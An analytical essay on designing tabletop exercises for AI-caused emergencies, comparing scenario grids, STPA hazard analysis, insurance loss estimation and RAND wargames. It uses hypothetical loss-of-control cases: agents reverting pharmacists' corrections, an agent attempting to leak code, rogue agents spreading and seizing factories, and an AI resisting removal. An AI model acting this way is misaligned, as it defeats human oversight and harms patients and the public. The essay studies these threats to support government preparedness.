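The theory behind the many-scenario approach comes from long-term policy analysis. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) define deep uncertainty to include disagreement about models, probabilities and the value of different outcomes. Under those conditions, they argue, any choice of three or four scenarios is "ultimately arbitrary". They also cite psychological research showing that people prefer stories that turn on one dramatic event to stories in which small changes accumulate, so a workshop is likely to neglect problems that emerge slowly.

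Their alternative, Robust Decision Making, uses a computer to generate hundreds to millions of plausible futures. Analysts then look for a strategy that does reasonably well in nearly all of them, even if it is the best in none. People propose strategies, and the computer searches for futures in which those strategies fail. The strategies that survive usually include plans to change course as new information comes in.

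To compare strategies, Lempert and colleagues use regret, the gap between what a strategy achieves in a given future and what the best available strategy would have achieved there:

regret = result of the best strategy in that future − result of the chosen strategy

Suppose a city can afford one of three preparations for AI-caused disruption. The invented figures below show the losses each would prevent, in millions of dollars, with the regret in brackets.

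| Preparation | Long power cut | Payments outage | Corrupted records | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator fuel | 10 (0) | 0 (9) | 0 (6) | 9 |
| Manual payment and record-keeping procedures | 1 (9) | 9 (0) | 6 (0) | 9 |
| A joint emergency desk | 6 (4) | 6 (3) | 5 (1) | 4 |

The joint desk is never the best choice but always close to it, so the city could pick it without agreeing on which disruption is most likely.

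Probabilities can still serve as a check. If the two other disruptions are equally likely, the desk prevents the most loss on average when the chance of a power cut is between about 29 and 58 per cent. An official who is 80 per cent sure of a power cut should buy fuel, but now has to justify that estimate. Lempert and colleagues recommend this kind of test, in which analysts work out how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. They also warn against mechanically choosing the strategy with the smallest worst regret, because a single far-fetched future can then determine the choice.

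They still prefer to include doubtful futures. If a scenario turns out to matter a great deal, analysts can examine it closely and discard it if it's implausible, but they can't examine a scenario that nobody wrote.

This method requires a way to work out how each strategy performs in each future. Lempert and colleagues used a computer simulation for this when they demonstrated their method on global sustainable development. Designers of AI scenarios have no trustworthy simulation of how AI agents would behave in an emergency. Mengesha and colleagues use human ratings instead.

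### Eight combinations for each class of threat

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) collects the usual criteria from the literature on scenario planning. Each scenario should be plausible, meaning it could happen, however unlikely. It should also be internally consistent, be relevant to the decision its audience faces, and challenge that audience's expectations. The set should be differentiated, meaning its scenarios differ in structure rather than being variations on one base case. Even a large set can fail this last criterion, as eight ransomware attacks on eight hospitals would, however realistic each one was.

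Abdelwahed and colleagues use a program to generate the set of scenarios. For one test, they encoded relations among six countries as of January 2021 and rules about which events could follow which. The program found eight possible outcomes within five events, including all three wars that broke out among those countries over the next five years. The researchers presumably knew about the wars when they wrote the rules, so this is weak evidence of foresight. The method also needs such rules, and nobody has tested ones for AI agents.

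Mengesha and colleagues get variety with a much simpler procedure. They start with four classes of threat and choose three dimensions for each class, with two possible values per dimension.

| Class of threat | First dimension | Second dimension | Third dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Capability concentrated or widely spread | Harm tangible or intangible | AI has improved itself or has not |
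| Concentration of power | Outcome intended or unintended | Actor authorised or unauthorised | AI acts alone or a person approves |
| AI and biology | Outcome intended or unintended | Actor authorised or unauthorised | Capability concentrated or widely spread |
| AI and cyberattacks | Outcome intended or unintended | Capability concentrated or widely spread | AI acts alone or a person approves |

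Mengesha and colleagues use three two-valued dimensions, which give eight combinations for each class, and look for a scenario to fill each combination. Where several scenarios would fit, they favour more severe ones, a rule that exercise designers may want to dispute. Four classes should yield 32 scenarios, but they refer to 28 in one place and 29 in another.

They then list 65 capabilities a government might need. Each capability is a function applied to a target. For example, containment applied to deployment means cutting off AI systems that are already in use. Raters assess each capability against each scenario with three yes-or-no questions, called gates, and two scales from 1 to 3.

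The gates test whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether the response would fail without it, and whether a competent government could improvise it in time. One scale measures how much the capability would change the course of the crisis, and the other measures the harm that using it would cause. Britain's experience shows why that harm deserves its own rating. Hallett quotes a government board's finding that lockdown partly accounted for a 25 per cent fall in economic output between February and April 2020. Earlier risk assessments had not considered the side effects of such measures.

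### One combination worked through

In one loss-of-control scenario, the capability is widely spread, the harm is tangible and the AI has not improved itself. The following invented incident would fit. Several hundred hospitals use the same AI agents to order medicines. After an update, the agents start cancelling and redirecting orders without instructions. At hour 6, a few pharmacists correct the orders by hand, and the agents change them back. At hour 30, a wholesaler notices the same pattern at 200 hospitals and phones the health ministry. By hour 72, wards are running out of some drugs.

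Raters assess containment applied to deployment, which here means ordering the supplier to cut the agents off everywhere. They must first decide when the government would use this capability. Mengesha and colleagues have them choose the earliest point in the timeline at which the need exists, a well-intentioned government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. The need exists from hour 0, but raters must also assume that capabilities that would normally come earlier, such as government monitoring, are absent. The ministry therefore learns nothing until the wholesaler calls, and the raters judge a cut-off at hour 30.

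| Criterion | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Yes | Someone has to stop the agents |
| Effectiveness | 2 of 3 | False orders stop, but staff still have to untangle the existing ones |
| Necessary | Yes | Hundreds of hospitals could not each stop their agents in time |
| Side effects | 2 of 3 | Hospitals have to order by telephone, which delays some treatment |
| Deployable without preparation | No | The ministry lacks the legal power and the technical contacts |

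Raters judge the last criterion at the latest point before delay makes the action less effective or more harmful. In this example, that point is also hour 30, because by hour 72 the shortages have reached patients.

A government can now apply whichever decision rule matches its priorities. Mengesha and colleagues compare five:

| Rule | What a capability needs to pass | Result here |
|---|---|---|
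| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness of at least 2, side effects of at most 2 | Pass |
| Decisive only | Effectiveness of 3, side effects of at most 2 | Fail |
| Do no harm | Effectiveness of at least 2, side effects of 1 | Fail |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2 | Pass |
| Worst case | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2, in a scenario that threatens human existence | Fail |

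A capability's score under a rule is the share of all scenarios in which it passes. Despite its name, the no-regret rule does not use the regret formula, and it allows moderate side effects. Small disagreements can also change the results. For example, the cut-off would pass the decisive-only rule if a rater gave it a 3 for effectiveness.

The answer to the question about improvisation shows what a government has to arrange before the emergency, and none of the five rules uses it. Here the government would have to settle who can order a supplier to shut down a product and whom to call at the company.

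### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues tested the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities. They did the rating themselves, giving each capability at most two ratings per scenario. They say they treat the results as tentative, and most of the numbers are best read as examples of what a full study could produce.

Coordination measures, namely mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, led the rankings under nearly every rule, which suggests that a government could start on them before deciding how much risk to accept. The exception was the decisive-only rule, because these measures were rated as helpful in most scenarios but almost never as decisive. Mobilising institutions passed that rule in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for cutting off deployed systems.

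One of the rating conventions may also favour coordination. When raters assess a capability, they assume that whatever it hands over to is already in place, so they rate a crisis committee as if it had a working containment team to call on. A real committee might meet promptly and find that nobody can carry out its decisions. Coordination's high ranking is still plausible, since knowing whom to call is useful in almost any crisis, but raters should test it again without that assumption.

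In some loss-of-control scenarios, raters judged up to 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a single gap could void the whole response. Taken literally, this is a demanding standard, because if each of 12 indispensable capabilities had an independent 90 per cent chance of working, all 12 would work only 28 per cent of the time. But the gate allows only yes or no, and real responses often continue with a poor substitute for a missing capability. The count is therefore better evidence that such scenarios need many capabilities at once than that any one failure would be fatal.

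The pilot also gives some idea of what governments could improvise. For loss of control, raters thought 62 per cent of the needs they identified would require advance preparation, compared with 36 per cent for cyberattacks, where existing institutions could handle more of the response. Ratings varied as much within a class of threat as between classes. If that holds in a larger study, an exercise programme with one scenario per class would miss about as much variety as it captured.

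### The judgements that remain

Declaring the dimensions lets critics see what the designers varied, but someone still has to choose them. In the British case, a grid of disease against scale would have made the missing pandemic obvious. Mengesha and colleagues say the British preparations also failed to anticipate that people without symptoms could spread COVID-19. The grid would not have revealed this unless someone had made symptomless spread one of its dimensions.

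The AI grid has a similar gap, since its six dimensions include neither the speed of the incident nor the delay before anyone detects it. Both largely determine what participants can do. In the hospital example, the ministry would have had an extra day if a wholesaler had called at hour 6. Adding both dimensions to every class would quadruple the set, from 32 scenarios to 128.

Hammond's objection about resources has some force here. Even the existing grid of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios has 1,820 cells. At five minutes each, one rater would need about 150 hours, and a reliable study needs several raters. Mengesha and colleagues suggest giving each rater an overlapping share of the cells. They also tried using language models as raters, but say researchers would first have to validate such ratings against expert judgement.

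Treating all scenarios equally doesn't make the result neutral either. In a set like the American one, a capability useful only against terrorism could score up to 80 per cent (12 of 15), and one useful only in the other emergencies at most 20 per cent. Nobody assigned those weights; they result from the mix of scenarios. The AI set gives its four classes roughly equal weight, which implies that concentration of power deserves as much attention as cyberattacks. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point out that explicit weights would bring back the predictions they wanted to avoid.

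A team can at least test whether the weights matter by doubling the weight of each class in turn and checking whether the leading capabilities change. If coordination stays near the top every time, people can work on improving it before they agree on the weights. If the order changes, the team needs to discuss its disagreement over the weights openly.

### Turning one cell into an exercise

A completed table shows which capabilities a government might need, but gives participants nothing to respond to. Someone has to choose a cell and write it up, and they should state the reason for their choice. Lempert and colleagues suggest that the most interesting futures are those in which a candidate strategy does badly, so a team could choose the cell that its current plan handles worst. If the team can't agree on that cell, it could draw one at random and publish the alternatives.

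Suppose the team picks the hospital incident. The cell specifies only that the agents are in wide use, the harm is tangible and the AI has not improved itself. The designers still have to set parameters such as the number of hospitals, the share of orders the agents alter and the 30-hour delay before anyone sees the pattern. They should record each one as an assumption and check that the assumptions are consistent. For example, if the agents altered every order, it would be implausible for nobody to raise the alarm for 30 hours.

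The facilitator can draft the injects from the timeline used for rating. Participants might start with an e-mail from a pharmacist, then receive the wholesaler's call, and later hear from a ward that has run out of a drug. The facilitator can draw the discussion questions from the raters' reasons. Since the raters decided that the ministry could not improvise a cut-off, the facilitator should ask who has the power to order one and what happens if the supplier refuses. If two raters disagreed about how much harm the cut-off would cause, participants can debate this with a hospital pharmacist in the room.

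In the last half hour, the facilitator can move to a neighbouring cell by changing one dimension, and ask which earlier decisions would still make sense. For instance, the facilitator might announce that the agents have left the orders alone and are instead giving doctors unreliable advice that damages trust in the hospitals. This is far less work than running a second exercise, though a group that has just spent two hours on medicine orders may not think very freshly about anything else.

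A team with time for four exercises can do better by running the four loss-of-control scenarios below. Between them, they include every pair of values from any two dimensions, so a weakness that appears only when two conditions combine has at least one chance to show up.

| Capability | Harm | Has the AI improved itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Widely spread | Tangible | No |
| Widely spread | Intangible | Yes |
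| Concentrated | Tangible | Yes |
| Concentrated | Intangible | No |

The selection halves the work of covering all eight combinations, but it can miss a weakness that appears only when three particular conditions coincide.

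## Consequences derived from hazard analysis and expert loss estimates

In the invented hospital incident, wards start running out of drugs at hour 72. A participant could fairly ask why this doesn't happen at hour 40 or after two weeks. A team that has only sorted its scenarios into a grid couldn't answer. Some researchers think designers can work out an answer before play in two steps. First, safety engineers trace how the people and machines in charge of a system could lose control of it. Then specialists experienced in pricing disasters estimate the size of the loss. For ShakeOut, designers calculated most of the consequences using wave physics and HAZUS, a damage program.

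### How control can fail

Engineers traditionally look for hazards by listing a system's parts and asking how each could break. This approach can miss accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts combine badly. Engineers in aviation, rail, car-making and defence also use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure of control, meaning that someone or something was supposed to keep the system within safe limits and didn't. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes the method's four stages. They are easiest to follow with an example such as the hospital incident, in which AI agents that order medicines begin to cancel and redirect orders.

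Analysts begin with losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people concerned refuse to accept, such as patients missing treatment. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Here the hazard is that orders no longer match what the wards need. A ward with full cupboards could go for days in this state without a loss. Reversing the hazard gives a safety constraint, which is a condition that somebody has to maintain. In this case, the constraint is that orders must match what the wards need.

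Next, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and how they learn the result. Pharmacists can correct an order. The supplier can update or suspend the agents, and the ministry might be able to order a suspension. Other lines show feedback: pharmacists see their own hospital's orders, and the supplier sees the agents' logs. No feedback line runs from the hospitals to the ministry, so the ministry hears nothing until a wholesaler calls at hour 30. A designer could spot that gap in the diagram before estimating anything.

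In the third stage, analysts consider four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. The table lists them for one action, the supplier suspending the agents.

| How the action can be unsafe | What it would mean here |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The agents go on altering orders |
| Someone takes it when it does harm | The supplier suspends agents that work properly, and hospitals without a manual procedure order nothing |
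| Someone takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The supplier suspends the agents before the hospitals have saved a list of pending orders |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The supplier restarts the agents before anyone has found the fault |

The fourth stage produces loss scenarios, which explain why someone might take an unsafe action or fail to take a necessary one. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) offers AI-related prompts for finding these causes. STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA. The prompts cover the control loop: the controller's decision rules, its model of the process, the process itself, the means of acting on and observing it, and the delays.

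Suppose the supplier's dashboard counts the orders that agents complete but not the medicines that arrive. At hour 20 the dashboard looks normal, so the supplier does nothing. The supplier, who is the controller here, has a false picture of the process even though no part has broken. Barrett and colleagues point out that an AI system can likewise operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard.

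### Turning the analysis into an exercise

Mylius tried the method on an AI company that uses an AI agent of unknown trustworthiness for confidential research. He listed 14 elements of the system, from users to software, along with six losses and 18 hazards, and found several unsafe versions of each control action. He then developed four of these into loss scenarios. In one, the developers are slow to shut the agent down after an attempted leak because they are under pressure to finish research tasks. The people who wrote the shutdown procedure had not foreseen that conflict.

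An exercise designer could use that scenario almost unchanged. Executives might learn, the day before a deadline, that the agent may have tried to leak code. They would then have to decide who can stop the agent and who is accountable for the missed deadline.

A designer can also take much of the script from the control diagram. Each feedback line can become an inject, because it shows who would learn something and from whom, and each control action can become a decision. Where a feedback line is missing, the designer should withhold information. In the hospital exercise, the person playing the supplier would receive the reassuring dashboard at hour 20, and the people playing the ministry would receive nothing.

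Mylius proposes that AI companies share their loss scenarios with government bodies, which could use them for response plans and tabletop exercises. He thinks this would work best if the analysis extended beyond the company's engineers to its senior leaders, regulators, incident-reporting bodies, and the firms that supply computing power and network connections. Companies may well hesitate to share good loss scenarios because these would reveal their weaknesses.

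The best evidence Mylius cites for the value of STPA comes from a Google pilot unrelated to AI. Two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service and found several defects. Had Google known of these defects earlier, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement relies on hindsight, but it answers the complaint that STPA takes too much effort. Mylius adds that analysts can save work by following only the unsafe actions that lead to one chosen loss.

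Barrett and colleagues limit their framework to a simple control system in operation. They have not fully dealt with systems of several AI agents, AI that modifies its own training, systems without a single controller, or controllers that are part human and part AI. The hospital incident involves hundreds of agents, so it falls outside the case they worked out. They also call it an open question whether the framework would suit AI that matches or exceeds human capability.

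### Paths without speeds

STPA is better at finding how an incident could unfold than how fast or how far. An analyst can write that the supplier suspends the agents too late, but the method doesn't determine how soon the supplier would have to act.

In the hospital example, a designer can work out a deadline from stock levels and delivery times, which a hospital pharmacist would know. If wards run out at hour 72 and a replacement order takes 36 hours to arrive, the hospitals must place it by hour 36. If the supplier suspends the agents at hour 30, the hospitals have six hours to reorder, but if it waits until hour 40, it is too late. The deadline also depends on how quickly the agents spoiled the orders, which the designer still has to assume.

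Investigations of real incidents could supply some of the missing speeds. Causality Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), a method related to STPA, is designed for such investigations and uses the same kind of control diagram. Investigators have applied it to the Boeing 737 Max accidents, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis. If AI companies used CAST after an incident, they could add the actual delays to the diagram, such as the hours between the first false order and the first phone call. Designers could then use those delays in scenarios, with caution if a newer AI system has replaced the one involved.

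Mylius accepts that the method is qualitative and that critics may find it subjective, but argues that expert judgement may be the most suitable basis because data on the risks of advanced AI are sparse and the possible harms severe. He adds that quantitative methods can fail when an event has no precedent. This is a reasonable defence of using STPA to find causes, but it doesn't help a designer who has to tell participants how many hospitals are short of drugs.

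### Stories that underwriters can price

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that experts can put numbers on unprecedented events if they have a detailed enough story to work from. The paper takes this approach from American insurance. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the US government sends insurers descriptions of invented attacks and requires them to estimate their losses.

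In one of these scenarios, a car bomb spreads radioactive material from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on Tuesday 19 September 2023. The scenario specifies the quantities, the wind's speed and direction, and the districts the contamination reaches. Insurers have to estimate the property damage, their clients' lost business, and the claims from injured workers. For the injury claims, they may assume medical costs for every employee in the area and no other claims. No such attack has happened in any city, but insurers can estimate these losses because they know which buildings and workers they cover in those districts.

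Carpenter and colleagues propose doing the same for AI. An agency, which could be a public body, a non-profit or an insurer, writes a detailed narrative of a catastrophe. A group of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, then estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost. Meanwhile, the underwriters revise their estimates for events that have actually happened. The agency combines the two sets of estimates, publishes them with the narrative, and repeats the process with a new narrative.

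The writers and underwriters are meant to learn from each other's work over time, but they stay separate within a round. The underwriters can then read a frightening story sceptically and give it a low probability. In the ShakeOut panels, the engineers who described the damage also helped to write the story, but they didn't have to judge how likely the earthquake was.

Carpenter and colleagues also say that a useful narrative names the actors, whether people, machines or nature, and links their actions in a sequence with enough context for someone to price the result. Ideally, it includes a turning point, where a different action by a person or a machine would have prevented the catastrophe. Checking for a turning point is a good test of an exercise scenario too, because participants have little reason to debate a decision that couldn't have changed anything.

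### The arithmetic of imagined losses

The formal model in *Dark Speculation* divides harmful events into those that people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. A new narrative moves an event from the last group into the second. For any one kind of catastrophe, the total loss up to time *t* is the sum of the individual losses:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

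N is the number of catastrophes that have happened by time *t*, and each Z is the cost of one of them. Mathematicians call this a compound Poisson process when the events arrive at random, at a steady average rate, and the costs are independent of one another. The expected loss per year is then a simple product:

expected yearly loss = frequency × average cost

For observed events, analysts can calculate the frequency by dividing the number of events by the years of observation, and the average cost from the bills. Imagined events have no such records, so the underwriters have to estimate both numbers. To get the overall estimate, analysts multiply frequency by average cost for each type of event and add the two results. Carpenter and colleagues deliberately leave out slow, steady harm, so the method suits sudden disasters better than gradual decline.

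They compare this estimate with that of an analyst who relies on history and notices imagined risks only some of the time. If π is the share that this analyst notices, the shortfall is:

shortfall = (1 − π) × frequency × average cost of imagined events

Suppose, with invented figures, that two AI incidents a year cost $5 million each, or $10 million a year. After reading a story about a collapse of the payments system, underwriters also expect one such collapse every 50 years, at a cost of $20 billion. That adds $400 million a year and brings the estimate to $410 million. An analyst who notices only a quarter of the imagined risk arrives at $110 million, $300 million lower.

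However, the formula measures distance from the underwriters' estimate, not from the true figure. If the collapse would happen only once in 500 years, the true figure is $50 million, and the less attentive analyst is much closer to it. Carpenter and colleagues call this danger "hyperanxiety". They acknowledge that someone who ignores an overblown story may avoid the error, and they rely on experienced underwriters to discount such stories. That may work, but they report no underwriters' estimates for any AI scenario, so nobody can yet tell how well underwriters would judge one.

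The Atlanta precedent supports only half of the proposal, because the insurers had to estimate the losses but not the probability. Even the losses were easier to estimate than those of an AI incident would be, because the government told the insurers exactly which districts the contamination would reach. AI scenario designers have no equivalent of that information or of ShakeOut's map of the shaking. Underwriters have limited evidence even for ordinary cyberattacks. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2023 review of cyber-insurance methods that found few papers had analysed the size of losses empirically.

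The model allows for mistakes about losses by adding a random error to each estimated cost and assuming that the errors average out to zero. The errors leave the expected loss unchanged but make the yearly loss less certain. In the example, if every collapse costs exactly $20 billion, the yearly loss has a standard deviation of about $2.8 billion. If the underwriters' errors have a standard deviation of $10 billion, that figure rises to about $3.2 billion. This small increase is reassuring only if the errors do average out, and underwriters who have read the same few reports about AI are likely to err in the same direction. Adding more underwriters wouldn't correct a mistake they all share.

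Carpenter and colleagues list several other limits, with replies to some of them:

| Limit they acknowledge | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Catastrophes may come in clusters or set off others, but the model treats them as independent | Analysts can modify the model, and speculation is still worthwhile |
| Writers may favour dramatic stories, or stories like those they already know | Biased speculation is better than none if it yields new scenarios, and varied teams and audits would help |
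| AI systems may favour harmful actions that people have not imagined | Some narratives should stay private, although this makes it harder to pool knowledge |
| A terrible imagined outcome could prompt the harshest regulation | Analysts must also consider how people would probably respond |

The reply about bias is convincing for collecting a wide range of stories, because a dramatic story can still reveal a weakness. It is less convincing for estimating losses, since a collection full of spectacular disasters could raise the total without making it more accurate. The clustering problem also matters for exercises, because one AI incident may help cause another within hours, and participants would need separate injects for both.

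An exercise designer could use the probability to choose the event and leave it out of the story, as the ShakeOut team did. An underwriter's opinion would be much easier to dispute than a record of past ruptures, so the designer should publish the reasons for the estimate along with the number.

### Borrowing the size of a known harm

An easier way to estimate the economic damage from an imagined event is to find a similar harm that economists have already studied. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, did this in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They used economic damage as a common measure to sort published accounts of AI loss of control by severity, from minor deviations to human extinction. They didn't set out to supply exercises, but their work shows how much a scenario designer could estimate by borrowing from existing studies.

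A review of 130 works found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 of them contained enough detail to estimate economic damage. An exercise designer using any of the other 28, even a vividly written one, would have to supply most of the parameters.

Stix and colleagues estimated the cost of the 12 scenarios in two ways. They used economists' existing estimates when these covered the same or a very similar outcome. For example, they assigned $543.5 trillion to each of the four scenarios that end in human extinction, which is the average of an older estimate of the cost of extinction and the world's total wealth. When no such estimate existed, they made their own rough calculation. They inferred the place, scale and duration from the story, then either looked for a comparable event or applied existing figures directly.

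Their estimate for a prolonged electricity crisis shows the last of these methods. In the original scenario, which Kalra and Boudreaux published in 2025, American utilities give AI systems more and more control over the grid. The systems pursue the wrong target, blackouts become longer and more frequent, and the disruption turns into an international crisis. Stix and colleagues assumed that between 5 and 15 per cent of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union would go unmet for three months. They multiplied the missing electricity by the value of lost load, which is what customers lose for each megawatt-hour that they want and don't get:

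| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Share of demand unmet | 5% | 15% |
| Missing electricity, EU | 33.8 million MWh | 101.25 million MWh |
| Missing electricity, US | 48.24 million MWh | 144.72 million MWh |
| Total missing | 82.04 million MWh | 245.97 million MWh |
| Value of lost load | $10,000 per MWh | $15,000 per MWh |
| Economic loss | $0.82 trillion | $3.69 trillion |

The average of the two cases is about $2.26 trillion, which they took as their estimate. (They print the low figure as $0.82 billion, but their own inputs give trillions, and so does the average.)

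Each step is easy to follow, and a critic can replace any number. The weakest borrowed number is the value of lost load, which comes from estimates for outages of 8 to 16 hours. Stix and colleagues apply it to a three-month crisis because rolling blackouts might cut each customer's power for about that long at a time. But over three months firms could move work to other hours or buy generators, which would lower the loss per megawatt-hour, or they could run out of money and close, which would raise it. In the high case, an electricity shortfall of only 15 per cent costs the United States about $2.2 trillion, roughly 30 per cent of its economic output for the quarter.

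The duration matters even more. If the crisis could last anywhere from three days to three months, the low figure would fall to about $27 billion, and the high figure would be more than 130 times the low one instead of 4.5 times. The value of lost load doesn't help to estimate the duration, which again depends on how long the AI systems keep interfering.

The calculation also runs in the wrong direction for a designer. Stix and colleagues assumed how much power would be missing, where, and for how long, and then calculated a loss in dollars. Participants from a hospital or a water company need the details of the outage, because they can't use a dollar figure to decide when to start a generator.

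### When a borrowed figure misleads

The electricity estimate is at least based on a similar kind of harm, because a lack of power affects a factory in much the same way whatever caused it. Another of the 12 estimates relies on a poorer match. In that scenario, an AI security system locks administrators out of computers across the United States, and hospitals, ports and other infrastructure slow drastically. Stix and colleagues compared this with a severe hurricane hitting the whole country. Hurricane Maria caused damage equal to 87 per cent of Puerto Rico's yearly output in 2017, and the same share of American output is $25.4 trillion. A similar calculation from Hurricane Sandy gives $1.28 trillion.

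They chose the hurricanes because both closed ports and disrupted health care and electricity. But hurricanes also tear off roofs and flood houses, which a computer lockout doesn't do. The borrowed figure therefore includes rebuilding costs that nothing in the scenario would cause. A designer who used the hurricanes as a guide might also expect repairs to begin once the event was over, as they do after a storm, but the AI system in this scenario resists removal.

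The published estimate of $13.3 trillion looks more exact than the evidence behind it. It is the arithmetic mean of the two hurricane figures, one of which is 20 times the other. With a gap that wide, the choice of average makes a large difference. A geometric mean, which differs from both figures by the same ratio, would give about $5.7 trillion.

The error bars on the graph in the *Playbook* have a similar problem. Stix and colleagues used a standard statistical method to calculate 50 per cent confidence intervals wherever they had more than one estimate. With just two estimates, the interval runs from one to the other. Calling it a 50 per cent interval makes sense only if the two estimates are independent, random measurements of the true loss. Here, both estimates are assumptions the researchers chose, so the interval mainly shows how far apart they set them.

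Stix and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They describe economic damage as the most workable measure, though perhaps not the perfect one, call several of the estimates conservative, and invite others to improve the calculations. They also say their category boundaries are meant to guide intuition and aren't exact. This is a fair defence for their purpose, since an error of a factor of three hardly matters when the scenarios range from a few billion dollars to hundreds of trillions. The same error would matter a great deal to a hospital deciding whether to buy two days' fuel or six.

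Stix and colleagues also meant to measure persistence, or how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it starts, which is close to what a designer most needs to know. But the published scenarios rarely discuss persistence in detail, so they used the same dollar figure for it as for severity, and both axes of their graph rely on one set of estimates.

### Combining the methods

A designer could still benefit from combining the methods. STPA can show that the scenario depends on how long a supplier takes to suspend its agents. A panel of people who have run such systems can then suggest a plausible range for that delay, say 4 to 40 hours, and hospital pharmacists can work out the shortages at both ends. If the ministry would need the same legal power at both ends, the designer can simply pick a delay. If the right decision changes at around 20 hours, the exercise should probably include that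 threshold, and participants should know that the delay is an assumption.

Setting the consequences before play requires guessing what the participants will do. An exercise with five decisions and three options for each has 243 possible routes, and no panel will estimate the damage on all of them, so designers usually prepare only a few likely routes. But participants in the hospital exercise might leave the agents running and ask the wholesalers to ignore the agents' orders, which none of the experts had considered. The prepared figures would then no longer apply, and someone in the room would have to decide what happens next.

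## Consequences decided during play by facilitators and participants

Some designers would welcome participants breaking the script by asking the wholesalers to ignore the agents' orders. They think that when nobody knows how an incident would develop, the scenario should fix only the opening and the points where participants must make a decision. The consequences then come from injects, an adjudicator or the participants.

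*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) distinguishes quantitative from qualitative wargames, using "wargame" for any realistic decision-making game, even one that isn't about war. In a quantitative wargame, players choose from a set list of moves, and the rules dictate what each move does. In a qualitative one, players describe in words what they would do, and anything possible in real life is a valid move. A moderator decides the result of a move if later play depends on it. Most tabletop exercises are qualitative, and those about AI incidents largely have to be, because nobody could write reliable rules for a quantitative game.

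RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, makes the fullest argument for open games about AI. Its games concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that can match people at every intellectual task, though the definition is disputed. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that games suit problems in which the important factors, or the relationships between them, are still unknown. They expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to settle much in advance. Even if the designer does not know how such a crisis would end, a game can show what officials would want to know, which capabilities they would try to use, and which plans they would wish they had.

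### Two turns written in advance

RAND has run hundreds of these games, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. Ten to 16 people usually meet for two hours, with no preparation. In the standard version, they play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in an emergency, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Participants represent the interests of their assigned post but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and everything it doesn't mention stays as it is today.

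Smith and colleagues describe four runs of one scenario, Robot Insurgency, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. An expert briefs the committee and answers questions, but the government doesn't know who is responsible for the attack. Participants discuss their aims and options, then recommend a course of action.

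The second turn takes place a week later. The committee learns that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through systems worldwide, and have begun taking control of factories. Their motives are unknown and they don't communicate. Participants advise the president again and then reconsider their earlier advice. In some runs they also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to find actions that could have prevented or softened it.

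RAND prepares both turns before play, so even if the committee recommends shutting down delivery robots in the first turn, the agents will still have spread by the second. Nobody has to judge whether a decision worked. This approach takes little effort, avoids the problem of unknown dynamics, and gives each group roughly the same crisis, but participants get no feedback on a bad decision except from one another.

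Participants can still find a real dilemma in these games. They thought an attack by China would be an act of war that called for a forceful response, including moves to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. But if rogue AI agents were responsible, participants wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. The government could hardly do both, so they looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They could find this conflict without a model of how AI agents behave because the conflict is between the possible responses.

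The same groups also wanted to attack the rogue agents, with ideas ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. The exercise shows that officials would want such an option, but not whether any version would work.

### Seven games about unrest

In the Societal Warfare scenario, China runs a coordinated influence campaign that exploits Americans' grievances about AI safety and about losing jobs to AI. The campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* combines the results of seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. The participants, who included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, played members of the Principals Committee. Notetakers recorded each discussion on a standard template, and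 the researchers then looked for recurring themes across the games.

Most of these themes concern the players' difficulties. Protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack were hard to tell apart, so the players struggled to decide in time who was behind the campaign and how to respond. They doubted that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses would be enough. They also noticed that state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies, and that the United States and its allies lacked ways to attribute an attack jointly. RAND recommends clarifying who has authority over such campaigns, writing playbooks, and building partnerships with AI developers before a crisis.

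The players also concluded that hostile messages succeed because their audiences already distrust the government and AI companies, not because the messages are convincing. This may well be true, but it needs more caution, because everyone at the table was playing a senior official and explaining a campaign whose success was written into the scenario. Surveys of people who had seen real influence campaigns would be better evidence.

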